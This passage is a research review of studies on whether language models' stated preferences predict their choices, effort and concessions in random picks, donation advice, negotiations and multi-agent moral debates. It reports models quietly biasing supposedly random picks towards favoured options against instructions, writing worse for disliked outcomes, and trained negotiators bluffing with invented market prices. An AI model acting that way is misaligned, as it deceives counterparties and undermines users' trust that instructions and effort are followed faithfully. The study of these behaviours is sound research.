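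The high-ranked side did not win reliably more often as the gap between the two utilities grew, which suggests that the prizes were not simply too small. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference, so a lack of time to think about the prizes probably doesn't explain the result either. The tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps did produce the highest win rate, 57.3%. The researchers trace this to the policy outcomes, where models seem to have written worse for the policies they ranked lowest rather than better for their favourites.

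The results for harmful outcomes and disliked policies suggest that an outcome can affect effort if the model objects to it strongly enough. Most of the low-ranked outcomes in the main comparison were not objectionable. Saving one person from terminal illness is good even though it ranks below saving 1,000, and utilities without a natural zero don't distinguish a lesser good from something bad. Most concessions also involve a lesser good, such as doing the infographic instead of the novel. A model might firmly resist terms it finds repugnant and still show no sign of caring which of two acceptable jobs it gets.

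Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that those preferences work as incentives or affect behaviour in other contexts. Their experiments support the claim about incentives well, at least for these models and for writing quality. The claim about other contexts is too broad, because the donation advice closely followed preferences that Slama and colleagues measured in separate conversations.

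### Random picks and failed transfers

A model's preferences can influence its choice even when the user has asked it to choose at random. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to rate how much they liked 100 leisure activities on a scale from 0 to 100. In new conversations, the models had to settle a disagreement among friends visiting Los Angeles by picking one of two activities completely at random. A model that followed the instruction would pick each activity about half the time. GPT-5.5's rating of an activity correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked that activity.

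The researchers then gave the models ways to choose randomly. When GPT-5.5 could look up the exact time, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often decided how to interpret the time after seeing it. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when choosing between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had rated at 73, and bottle service at a nightclub, which it had rated at 20.5. It applied one rule when that rule selected the mountain and another when the first would have selected the nightclub. With a coin flip, the correlation for GPT-5.5 fell to 0.14, probably because heads naturally stands for the first option, which leaves little room to reinterpret the result.

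Bias also decreased when models reasoned for longer, and two Claude models showed none at the highest reasoning setting. The ratings might partly reflect what the model thinks would be good for the friends. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of this and found that the model's own preferences usually explained the picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out the other explanation. Under either explanation, a ranking from one conversation predicted choices in another, even though those choices went against explicit instructions. If two negotiating agents agreed to settle a dispute at random, the agent making the draw could bias it in the same way.

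An exploratory experiment in the same paper does find a connection between preference and effort. The researchers told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. They also asked each model how much it would like each recipient to get a donation. The answers correlated with the number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

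With only about fifteen recipients, chance alone produces a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 about one time in twenty, so only the result for Claude is reasonably firm. The researchers also excluded outright refusals, and GPT-5.5 refused nearly all transfers to American political parties and campaigns. Still, the positive result in all three models is suggestive.

The experiment differs from Zhou and Ackerman's in ways that could explain why only one of them found an effect. In the writing competition, a model that wanted to save lives could act on that preference only indirectly, by writing a better paragraph about something unrelated. In the transfer task, the model's job is to send the money, and after every error it decides again whether to send it to a recipient it has rated. The number of attempts therefore reflects a series of choices about that recipient. A model might object to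 some of the recipients, such as the Chinese Communist Party, whereas most of the competition prizes were benign. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them can't establish which difference matters.

Two of the three models tried hardest when they could choose the recipient. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still trying in 68% of these runs when the researchers stopped them after 300 turns. It made fewer attempts when the researchers assigned it the same recipients, so the recipients themselves don't explain its persistence. A model might likewise be more persistent in defending terms it proposed than terms somebody else assigned to it, even if it ranks them equally, and utilities over outcomes would not reflect this difference.

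### Choices and incentives

Most of these results would fit the explanation that elicited preferences carry over well to other choices between the same items, such as donation advice and supposedly random picks, but poorly when they have to give the model a reason to do some other task better, as in the reading questions and the writing competition.

The best single test of this explanation is *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026), which offered models the same reward in both settings. It asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, from planning a holiday to counting to a billion. In separate conversations, the models chose between two tasks and expected to carry out the one they chose. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the alternative. When it switched, its ratings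 of the two tasks did not differ significantly.

The researchers then attached rewards and threats to the tasks. A promise of $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task. When the models had no choice of task, the same promise and other encouraging messages had mixed effects on the quality of their work, even though the models reported higher motivation. This is what the explanation predicts. The main exception was a threat of losing money, which increased effort in most of the models.

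Discouraging messages, unlike encouraging ones, reliably made the work worse. This resembles the effect of the harmful outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, but one of the messages included the words "there is no point in trying hard", so a model that then tried less may have been following a hint rather than acting on a preference. Models told to try harder in the writing competition may likewise have been following the instruction. Models respond readily when told how much effort to make, but much less readily when they have to infer it from a reason.

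Reported motivation also correlated with the quality of the work across tasks, at about 0.33. This does not establish that motivation acts as an incentive, because it compares different tasks. A model may both dislike counting to a billion and do it badly because the task is tedious and practically impossible. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by holding the task constant and changing only the outcome. Nahum and colleagues also tested older models, but the choices between tasks have since been replicated in stronger ones. Wang and colleagues found that when models had to start the tasks they chose, more capable models chose more consistently. Their study had no separate questionnaire to compare with these choices, so it shows only that the choices are orderly.

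Other results show that preferences don't always carry over, even when the new task is also a choice. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models medical cases and let them diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers also asked each model for the probability that the patient had the disease and for the relative losses it assigned to a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral. A model that acts on its stated losses should choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

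Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance of disease, and the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 0.5 for a deferral and 2 for a missed disease. The expected loss is then 0.4 for ruling the disease out, 0.5 for deferring and 0.8 for diagnosing it, so the model should rule it out. If the model's stated loss for a missed disease is 10 instead, the expected loss of ruling it out is 2, and the model should defer. The models' stated losses for a missed disease were often higher than their decisions implied.

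The models' stated costs matched their decisions in only 24% to 60% of cases. For one setting of GPT-5, they did worse than picking one of the three actions at random. Costs inferred from the decisions matched 61% to 82% of the time. This comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers scored them on the same decisions they were inferred from, and because some models deferred so often that their decisions were easy to match. But the stated costs performed poorly even without that comparison.

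The medical decisions are choices, like the donation advice, but they require more than an order of preference. A model can recommend one of two entities by knowing only which ranks higher, but to decide whether to defer, it has to weigh one kind of outcome against another at a particular rate. Abels and colleagues' games also required such rates, and there too the questionnaire answers led to wrong predictions. The explanation should therefore be narrowed to say that mainly the order of the items carries over well. Even the rates inferred from behaviour depended on how the case was presented, since they changed substantially when Yamin and colleagues added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt.

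The context of a choice can also outweigh a preference. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models how they intended to behave in specific situations and then put them in those situations. When both parts took place in the same conversation, intentions and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average across tasks measuring risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. When they took place in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The correlation for honesty, which the researchers measured by how well a model's confidence tracked its accuracy, fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

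The sycophancy task is the closest of these to a negotiation under pressure. The researchers modelled it on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which a person has to answer after everyone else has agreed on a different answer. The models' reports of how they would behave were fairly stable between conversations, with a correlation of 0.59, but their actual behaviour showed no correlation between the two settings. Kocielnik and colleagues infer that having the questionnaire in view influenced how the models then behaved. A questionnaire can't predict whether a model will yield to pressure if the model has no steady tendency to yield or resist.

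When the researchers combined all the tasks, only two of the eleven models kept a clearly positive link between what they reported in one conversation and what they did in another. The questionnaires asked about conduct, not outcomes, so the study doesn't test elicited utilities. But it shows why researchers should measure utilities and concessions in separate conversations. Within a single conversation, a model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers could make its concessions seem more predictable than they are.

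### Which of the two a concession resembles

A concession can resemble a choice or an incentive, depending on how the other agent asks for it. Suppose the second agent in the opening example asks for one of the model's two jobs and doesn't mind which. The model must then choose whether to give up the novel or the infographic, the same two items it compared in the questionnaire. The evidence from donation advice and random picks suggests that its elicited utilities would predict this choice well.

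If the second agent keeps asking for the novel by name, the model has to decide whether to grant the request. Its preference for the novel now has to act more like an incentive, giving it a reason to resist, find arguments and disappoint the other agent. The evidence that elicited preferences do this is much weaker. The request also involves preferences about the conversation itself, which a questionnaire about jobs doesn't measure. In Wang and colleagues' study, models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the user probably wouldn't want to hear. The study's estimates imply that, other things being equal, a model would choose such a question over one with a welcome answer only about one time in seven. If a model dislikes giving unwelcome answers, its dislike of refusing may be stronger than its preference for the novel.

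Refusing to concede still differs from writing a better essay for a prize, because the refusal directly determines whether the model keeps the novel. Each attempt at a transfer likewise directly concerned the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman's null result may therefore understate how much preferences matter in a negotiation, and the transfer experiment is probably the better guide. It found a moderate relationship, though the only obstacle was a faulty tool and nobody was asking the model to stop.

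Elicited utilities should therefore be better at predicting what a model offers than how long it holds out. In the opening example, the model first offers the infographic, which fits its ranking and which a questionnaire could plausibly have predicted. But nothing in these studies suggests that the 97 picks out of 100 would have predicted whether the model would hand over the novel after two more requests or twenty.

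## What models concede when they bargain over payoffs they were given

Suppose a model ranks the novel far above the infographic on a questionnaire, yet gives up the novel in one negotiation after another. The ranking may never have reflected anything stable, or the model may rank the jobs as the questionnaire suggests but bargain badly. Experiments with assigned payoffs help separate these explanations because the prompt states the payoff outright. If a model's concessions don't follow even a stated payoff, then concessions that don't follow an elicited utility function don't necessarily show that the model's values are unstable.

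Mahajan and colleagues found that models often failed to follow their own value rankings when the instructions included them, so models may have trouble acting on any written ranking. This weakens the objection that a model might pursue an assigned payoff less firmly than a preference of its own.

### A car sale with ten terms

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car with each other. The contract had ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, car model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. For each trial, the researchers drew random weights for the buyer and the seller, and each agent's utility was the weighted sum over the terms. They rescaled the utilities so that an agent's ideal contract scored 1 and its worst feasible contract scored 0, the same as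 no deal.

Each agent's prompt listed its preferences as critical, important or flexible. In some conditions, the prompt also listed the other side's preferences this way and included advice to demand something in return for every concession. Each condition had 100 trials.

| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Trials without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
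| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew what the other side wanted, the buyer's average utility rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, even though such knowledge should make logrolling easier. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the seller's loss is less certain. These averages cover only the trials that ended in agreement. If failures count as 0, the seller's average falls from about 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's hardly changes. Either way, the information did not help the seller. In a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016.

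The informed agents were aware of the other side's preferences when they made their offers. The researchers used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about what the other side wanted from its written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, roughly 70% of the informed agents' beliefs matched one of the other side's five most important preferences. In one trial, the buyer noted before any offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service. Since the prompt listed these preferences, the accuracy may come more from reading the list than from insight.

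Sellers and DeepSeek buyers tended to move their offers towards what they believed the other side wanted, whereas Qwen buyers tended to do the opposite. When an agent made such a concession, the same offer rarely improved the terms that mattered most to that agent. This measure would miss a reward in the other side's next offer, but the final contracts show the same pattern. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded the car model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return, as the average difference was less than $1,000.

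Few of these concessions strictly contradict the assigned utilities, because almost any contract was better than no deal. But they show that a seller's weights poorly predict what it gives up and what it gets in return.

### The pull of the first price

Cosentino and colleagues also compared the final price with the two agents' price weights in 123 trials in which they bargained over a sedan. The final price was only weakly related to either agent's weight and strongly related to the opening anchor, the first price that either agent proposed. If the agents had traded terms efficiently, a seller who cared mostly about price would have got a high one and conceded on other terms.

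The design may have contributed to both results. The agents saw only the headings, not the weights, so two sellers for whom price was "important" could have had weights that differed by a factor of nearly two without knowing it. The rules also carried over any term that a counter-offer left out, so a price stayed in place until someone changed it. Because the agents chose their own opening prices, the correlation cannot separate the influence of the first price from that of whatever led an agent to choose it. Whatever the cause, an observer who knew only the first price could have predicted the final price better than one who knew either agent's price weight.

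The researchers then tried to make the agents trade more deliberately by having both write a plan before every offer, with one term to concede, one term to demand in return, and a package combining the two. Among informed agents, the plan made little difference to efficiency. The average distance to the nearest contract that couldn't be improved for one side without hurting the other was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it. The share of trials without agreement rose from 13% to 20%, but this may be chance, since two runs of the same condition, in which agents had neither information nor plans, had failure rates of 13% and 5%.

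The plans didn't help because writing out a trade is useful only if an agent also plans for the reply. In one exchange, for example, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller responded with its own plan, which added accessories but demanded that the trade-in value go back to $5,000. Each package made sense alone, but the seller's undid the gain the buyer had asked for.

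### Same payoff, different concessions

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, kept the payoffs fixed and changed the model. They took a small Qwen model (4 billion parameters) already trained as an assistant, and trained a separate copy for each of six kinds of negotiation. Their method, SocialRL, uses reinforcement learning to make behaviour that earns a high score more likely, with the score based only on the final outcome. For the two tasks about prices, the copies first learned to imitate example negotiations.

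In one task, a buyer negotiates over an item listed on Craigslist. The buyer's utility is 1 if it pays its target price or less and 0 if it pays the full listing price. With a target of $209 and a listing price of $275, the untrained model opened at $209 and eventually accepted $275. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250, and accepted $190.

The averages follow the same pattern. Converted to these two prices, the untrained buyer's first offer averaged about $212, its second $232 and its fourth $239. The trained buyer's offers averaged about $111 at first, then $161, $194 and $210. The untrained buyer also mentioned its target price in more than half of its messages, so the seller knew how much room there was to bargain.

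| Subject of the negotiation | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a Craigslist item | 0.318 | 0.583 |
| Purchase with a private price limit | 0.174 | 0.838 |
| Time of a meeting | 0.301 | 0.540 |
| Employment contract | 0.479 | 0.594 |
| Division of books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 |
| Division of camping supplies | 0.476 | 0.503 |

The average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619, matching the far larger GPT-5.1, though GPT-5.5 reached 0.708. Part of the improvement came from bluffing, with the trained Craigslist buyers sometimes citing market prices they had made up.

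Training also changed what the models gave up. In employment negotiations, the share of agreements that gave the worker its preferred workplace rose from 39% to about 70%, as the model learned to keep the terms with the highest weights and bargain over the others. When dividing camping supplies, the untrained model once asked for all three packages of food, then asked for only one after a single refusal. The trained model set minimums for the supplies it valued most and conceded mainly on the one it valued least.

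In the division of books, hats and balls, the untrained model was assigned 5 points each for hats and balls and nothing for books. When the other side resisted, it accepted a deal that left it with only a book. If a researcher had elicited these values instead of assigning them, the same concession would have looked like strong evidence that the model did not really hold them. But the values were in the prompt, and training on outcomes made such concessions less common without changing the values.

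### Generous offers without a conversation

Models also concede when nobody is arguing with them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models from 2024 and a set of Bayesian agents in a game of trading coloured chips. The Bayesian agents are programs written for this game that track how much the other players might value each colour, rule out values that conflict with what those players accept or reject, and propose the trade with the highest expected gain.

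Three players of the same kind start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. The players propose trades in rotation for nine turns, and the other two can accept or reject each proposal. They cannot send messages.

In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the largest possible joint gain and groups of people achieved 59%. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered, while the models often offered more than they requested, up to five chips for one. Offering more chips is not necessarily a concession, since a proposer who trades five chips worth $0.10 each for one worth $0.90 gains $0.40. But the models' proposals also tended to bring the proposer little gain by its own assigned values, and they would have caused it a loss more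 often than people's proposals would have.

Other copies of the same model usually accepted these offers, but high acceptance was not a sign of good play. The Bayesian agents made demanding proposals that were often rejected, and still achieved 74% to 80% of the possible gain across the versions of the game. The language models often committed their chips early and then lacked the ones they needed for better trades later. Prompting the model to generate several proposals and then choose among them made no substantial difference.

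Current models might play better, and the game is far from a dialogue. But because the players don't talk, repeated requests and emotional appeals cannot explain these concessions.

### Partway towards the predicted terms

Assigned payoffs may still have some influence. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured how much they matter by comparing models with an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own, given what it has learned about the other. A manufacturer that makes goods for $30 each negotiates with a retailer that sells them for $60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The prompts also state how much of its payoff each side loses with every round of delay. These losses represent each side's patience, which largely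 determines the division in Rubinstein's theory.

The full study covers 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, where each model negotiated with a copy of itself, 98.9% of the negotiations ended in agreement, and the models achieved 95.4% of the available profit before the cost of delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

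The models' concessions responded to the payoffs. Patience shifted the terms in the predicted direction, but the splits stayed closer to even than the theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer should have received about 13% of the profit but received 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, it should have received about 91% but received 71%. Patience explained only about 14% of the variation in the buyer's share. The researchers' full statistical model, which also included the buyer's demand, the first proposer and the language model's capability tier, explained about 15%.

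A pull towards even splits matters most when the parties value things differently. Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of small Llama models divide 100 units each of two goods. In the basic version, one agent gets 2 points per unit of the first good and 1 per unit of the second, and the other agent has the opposite values. Together they earn a maximum of 400 points if each takes all of its preferred good, and 300, or 75% of the maximum, if they split both goods equally. In free dialogue, the models' agreements averaged 75% to 76% of the maximum, about what equal splits would produce. Someone who knew both agents' values would have expected each agent to make large concessions on its less valuable good and none on the other, but that prediction would often have been wrong.

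### Agreeableness or error

Many researchers blame early concessions on the training that makes models pleasant assistants. Hua and colleagues attribute them to dispositions such as transparency, agreeableness and eagerness to reach consensus. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* traces negotiation failures to earlier training that rewards fluency and agreeableness. The explanation is plausible because raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, and a habit of agreeing with users could carry over to opponents.

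The reasons models concede are still mostly conjecture. Qian and colleagues call the causes of the models' behaviour "opaque" and suggest that risk aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes and training on cooperative dialogue may contribute. Albayaydh and Zhao say their experiments can't distinguish concessions made to please from errors in reasoning. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training for agreeableness, but none of these studies does this. Even in SocialRL, the starting model had already been trained as an assistant.

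SocialRL provides direct evidence that training can make a model concede more or less readily. In the division of camping supplies, the untrained model conceded too much in 17.3% of games. Imitating examples raised this to 29.4%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 13.6%. The reinforcement-learning version was also more polite, even though it conceded less. It used courteous language in 59% of its messages, compared with 16% before training, and firm commitments rose from 1% to 11%.

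A general tendency to please is also a poor explanation for some of the differences between models and roles. When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different companies, Qwen3-Max kept 21% of the profit as a seller to Gemini-3-Pro but got 61% when they swapped roles. Agreeableness should have lowered its share in both roles. In the price negotiations of *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer but closed the fewest deals, 86.4% of those that could have benefited both sides. If its concessions came mainly from a tendency to please, it should have closed more.

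Some concessions may come from the instructions. The prompts in the car study included the line "Making a deal is important!" and instructed agents to seriously consider offers that seemed reasonable, so a seller that conceded may have been following these instructions.

Arithmetic errors account for some of the worst deals. Liang and Xu instructed the models to reject any contract with a negative expected profit. Suppose a retailer pays $2,300 for 40 units that sell for $60 each, and demand averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10. Because demand will sometimes fall short, expected sales are only about 36 units. Expected revenue is therefore about $2,160, and the expected loss is about $140. A model that multiplies 40 by $60 gets $2,400 in revenue and a profit of $100, so it may accept the contract.

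Loss-making contracts were common only in weaker models. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the flagships. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B are the only two models that do not reason at length before answering, but they are also the oldest, so reasoning can't be isolated as the cause. Still, miscalculation explains the pattern better than agreeableness does. Most of the losses fell on buyers, who had the harder calculation, and the flagships never accepted a loss-making contract from copies of themselves, although they are trained as assistants too.

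Planning seems to be a separate weakness. Before training, the small model studied by Hua and colleagues inferred the other side's preferences with about 62% accuracy but predicted the other side's next action with only about 54%. Across trained versions of the model, results correlated with accuracy in predicting the next action but hardly with accuracy in inferring preferences. This fits the car sale, where sellers knew what the buyer wanted but failed to use that knowledge. Asking the untrained model to write down both kinds of prediction lowered its average score from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it on examples of this reasoning raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on examples of actions alone.

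The best evidence for yielding under pressure comes from negotiations in which no profitable deal was possible because the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, GPT-4.1 as a seller accepted a price below its minimum in 11.5% of such negotiations with OpenAI's o3. Its average over five opponents was 2.3%, so practically all of these losses came against o3. Comparing a price with a fixed minimum requires almost no arithmetic, and GPT-4.1 did it reliably against the other opponents. The agents could also offer extras besides money, which didn't count toward the payoff, so the seller may occasionally have thought that an extra made up for the low price. Even then, the opponent's tactics made the difference, and it is unknown whether they exploited a wish to please or some confusion.

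### What a prediction of concessions has to include

An elicited utility function does not include any of the influences these experiments found. The opening offer is the easiest of these to record. As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. The o3 seller captured 77% of the available gain and still closed 95.6% of the deals that could have benefited both sides. Proposing first does not seem to give an advantage by itself, since buyers in the manufacturer-retailer negotiations received 54% of the profit when they proposed first and 53% when they did not. Predicting concessions therefore requires knowing the opening offer as well as who made it.

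Role matters too, but neither buyers nor sellers consistently concede more. Sellers did worse than buyers in the car sale. In the tournament that included o3, sellers captured more than half of the gain in nearly every pairing, perhaps because the seller always named the first price. Swapping roles within the same experiment is the only reliable way to measure how much of a concession is due to the role.

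The effect of the order in which issues come up is harder to assess, because the car study left the order to the agents and the other studies had little or no order to vary. It could matter a great deal, because a model that gives up the infographic before the other agent has asked for anything else can no longer offer it in exchange for keeping the novel. The chip traders lost opportunities in the same way when they traded their chips away too soon.

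The number of turns affects concessions through the prompt's instructions as well as through the passage of time. In the car sale, the prompt encouraged the agents to converge from the sixteenth turn on, and from the thirty-first it told them to accept any offer above their no-deal value. Late concessions are therefore weak evidence of anything except that the agents followed instructions. When Liang and Xu's prompts no longer described a loss from delay, the models bargained for longer, although two agents actually lose little by exchanging another message in either case.

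Agents can pressure each other through messages as well as offers. When the same researchers restricted the agents to numerical offers, the share of the profit that GPT-5-mini received as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. The effect differed between developers, and some Google models shifted in favour of the seller instead. A model may therefore concede more or less in a game without messages than in dialogue, even with the same payoff and the same partner.

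Differences in skill can change the terms of a deal even between models from one company. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, it left 35% of the profit to GPT-5-mini, but when GPT-5-mini was the seller, it left 52% to GPT-5.2. Skill also varies with the type of negotiation, so researchers can't measure it once and apply the result everywhere. Hua and colleagues found that training a model to negotiate meeting times lowered its score in Craigslist bargaining from 0.318 to 0.167 and in employment negotiations from 0.479 to 0.311.

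## What models give up when they argue over a moral judgement

When models debate a moral judgement instead of bargaining over an assigned payoff, researchers can compare each model's first verdict with its last.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, ran more than 30,000 debates over moral judgements. They used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. A model could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or say that it needed more information. The main experiments paired GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent gave a verdict and a short explanation. If the verdicts differed, the agents read each other's answers and tried again, for up to four rounds. They were instructed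 to make the correct verdict their top priority and not to switch just to reach consensus.

In simultaneous debates, both agents answer at the same time in every round. GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini. Claude and Gemini revised theirs in 28% to 41% of debates. Many debates ended in immediate agreement, which left nothing to revise. GPT-4.1 and Gemini went past the first round in 464 debates, and GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of them. Depending on the pair, 9% to 17% of debates never reached agreement.

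GPT-4.1 seemed much less firm in its moral views in sequential debates than in these results. In a sequential debate, the second agent reads the first one's verdict and explanation before giving its own. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it at once in nearly 90% of debates, compared with 66% when the two answered simultaneously. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, Claude agreed at once in only about 40%, so reading GPT-4.1's verdict may have pushed Claude away from it. Gemini agreed at once in roughly 90% of debates when it spoke second, whichever model it followed.

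Speaking order also mattered with three agents. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of debates ended with GPT-4.1's preferred verdict, that the other party is at fault. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

### A ranking, a habit and a crowd

To separate these influences, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a model of choice to all the verdicts. It gives each possible verdict a score, which is the sum of five terms:

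score = baseline + dilemma + inertia + conformity to earlier rounds + conformity within the round.

The baseline is how strongly a model favours a verdict across all the posts. The dilemma term is how strongly the facts of one post favour it, and is the same for every model. Inertia is added only to the score of the verdict the model gave in the previous round. The two conformity terms grow with the number of times the verdict has already come up, in earlier rounds or earlier in the current one. The probability of choosing a verdict is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the five verdicts' scores.

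A term of 2.12, for example, multiplies the odds of a verdict by e^2.12, or about 8.3. The table shows these multipliers.

| Model | Own verdict in the previous round | Each mention in earlier rounds | Each mention earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose that only two verdicts are possible, and that the baseline and dilemma terms together put "the other party is at fault" ahead by 1.5, a figure invented for illustration. Answering alone, GPT-4.1 would choose this verdict 82% of the time. If another agent has just said that the poster is at fault, that rival verdict gains 2.22, the fitted estimate for GPT-4.1. The first verdict is then 0.72 behind, and GPT-4.1 would choose it only 33% of the time. Starting from the same lead, Claude would still choose it 81%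 of the time after the other agent disagreed.

If the two agents instead answer simultaneously and GPT-4.1 has already given its favoured verdict, inertia adds 2.12 to that verdict in the next round. The other agent's answer adds only 0.26 to the rival. The lead grows to 3.36, and GPT-4.1 repeats its verdict about 97% of the time, even though its preference between the verdicts is the same in both cases.

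The baseline is the nearest counterpart to an elicited utility. Like a utility in a Thurstonian model, it is fitted to choices and doesn't depend on what anyone else has said. A questionnaire given in fresh contexts could measure the baseline and the dilemma term, but not inertia or conformity. These omissions are serious for GPT-4.1. When there are two possible verdicts, a single earlier speaker who gave the other verdict is enough to overturn any lead below 2.22. This applies to any verdict that GPT-4.1 would choose less than about 90% of the time when alone.

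The comparison with utilities is loose in one respect, because a verdict about strangers on Reddit isn't an outcome the language model could gain or lose. The fitted model also has no term for a language model's own view of a particular post. If GPT-4.1 consistently judged a post differently from the other models, it would repeat its verdict in every round, and the fit would count this as inertia.

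Some of the inertia may well be steady judgement of this kind. The researchers also had each model judge the posts alone three times. GPT-4.1's solo verdicts matched its first verdicts in simultaneous debates 85% to 87% of the time, compared with 71% to 78% for Claude and 53% to 54% for Gemini. The models rank in the same order by inertia. However, three models are too few to establish a pattern, and GPT-4.1's match rate is high partly because it gives most posts the same verdict.

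Gemini's low figure is a reason for caution about questionnaires. When it judged posts alone, it blamed only the other party in about 27% of cases and both parties in about 25%. In the first round of a simultaneous debate, before it had read anything from another agent, these shares were about 51% and 7%. The instructions for the two tasks differed in several ways, so it is unclear what caused the change, but Gemini's solo answers would have mispredicted its opening position in the debate.

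Some models don't conform. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed about as much inertia as GPT-4.1, but its odds of choosing a verdict halved when that verdict had been stated earlier in the same round. Models that revise often don't always move towards the other side either. Llama 3.1 8B revised in 45% of debates, more than any other model, and still failed to reach agreement in 28% to 31%.

### The values that models cite

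The models' explanations give some evidence of why they changed their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a separate model to label each explanation with up to five of 48 values. GPT-4.1 appealed to personal boundaries, autonomy and honest communication more than its partners did, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to constructive dialogue and empathy.

The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of values two explanations shared by the number of distinct values in the two combined. If each explanation has five values, sharing two gives an overlap of 0.25 and sharing three gives 0.43. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the average overlap rose from 0.27 to 0.43 for Claude and Gemini, from 0.27 to 0.42 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and from 0.35 to 0.45 for Claude and GPT-4.1. In debates that never reached agreement, it rose by 0.04 at most. When Claude and Gemini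 changed their verdicts, they often adopted GPT-4.1's appeals to personal liberty. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict when debating Claude, but when it did, it most often adopted appeals to empathy.

Persuasion could explain this, but the models may also have changed their verdicts first and then cited values that fit. A model that has switched to blaming the other party must explain why, and a violated boundary is an obvious explanation. Across all rounds in which two models gave the same verdict, the average overlap was 0.42 to 0.48, so models that had switched cited roughly the reasons expected from any model with their new verdict.

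An experiment with the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) also suggests that cited values have little influence on who gives way. When the researchers told the models to emphasise empathy, the share of GPT-4.1's messages that cited it rose from about 25% to 48%, but the length of the debates and the revision rates hardly changed.

Other instructions did change the revision rates. When the prompt made consensus as important as correctness, all three models revised more often. The increase was largest for GPT-4.1, though it still revised least. The share of debates that ended without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% when GPT-4.1 debated Gemini and from 9.4% to 6.2% when it debated Claude, but rose slightly when Claude debated Gemini. When the prompt told the models to prioritise convincing their opponent, they revised less, and 15% to 24% of debates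 ended without agreement. An instruction about goals can therefore change how much a model concedes even when the facts of the case and the available arguments stay the same. Developers can also build in a similar pressure. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) gave a model no reward when a moral negotiation ended without agreement.

### Positions that a first answer may not show

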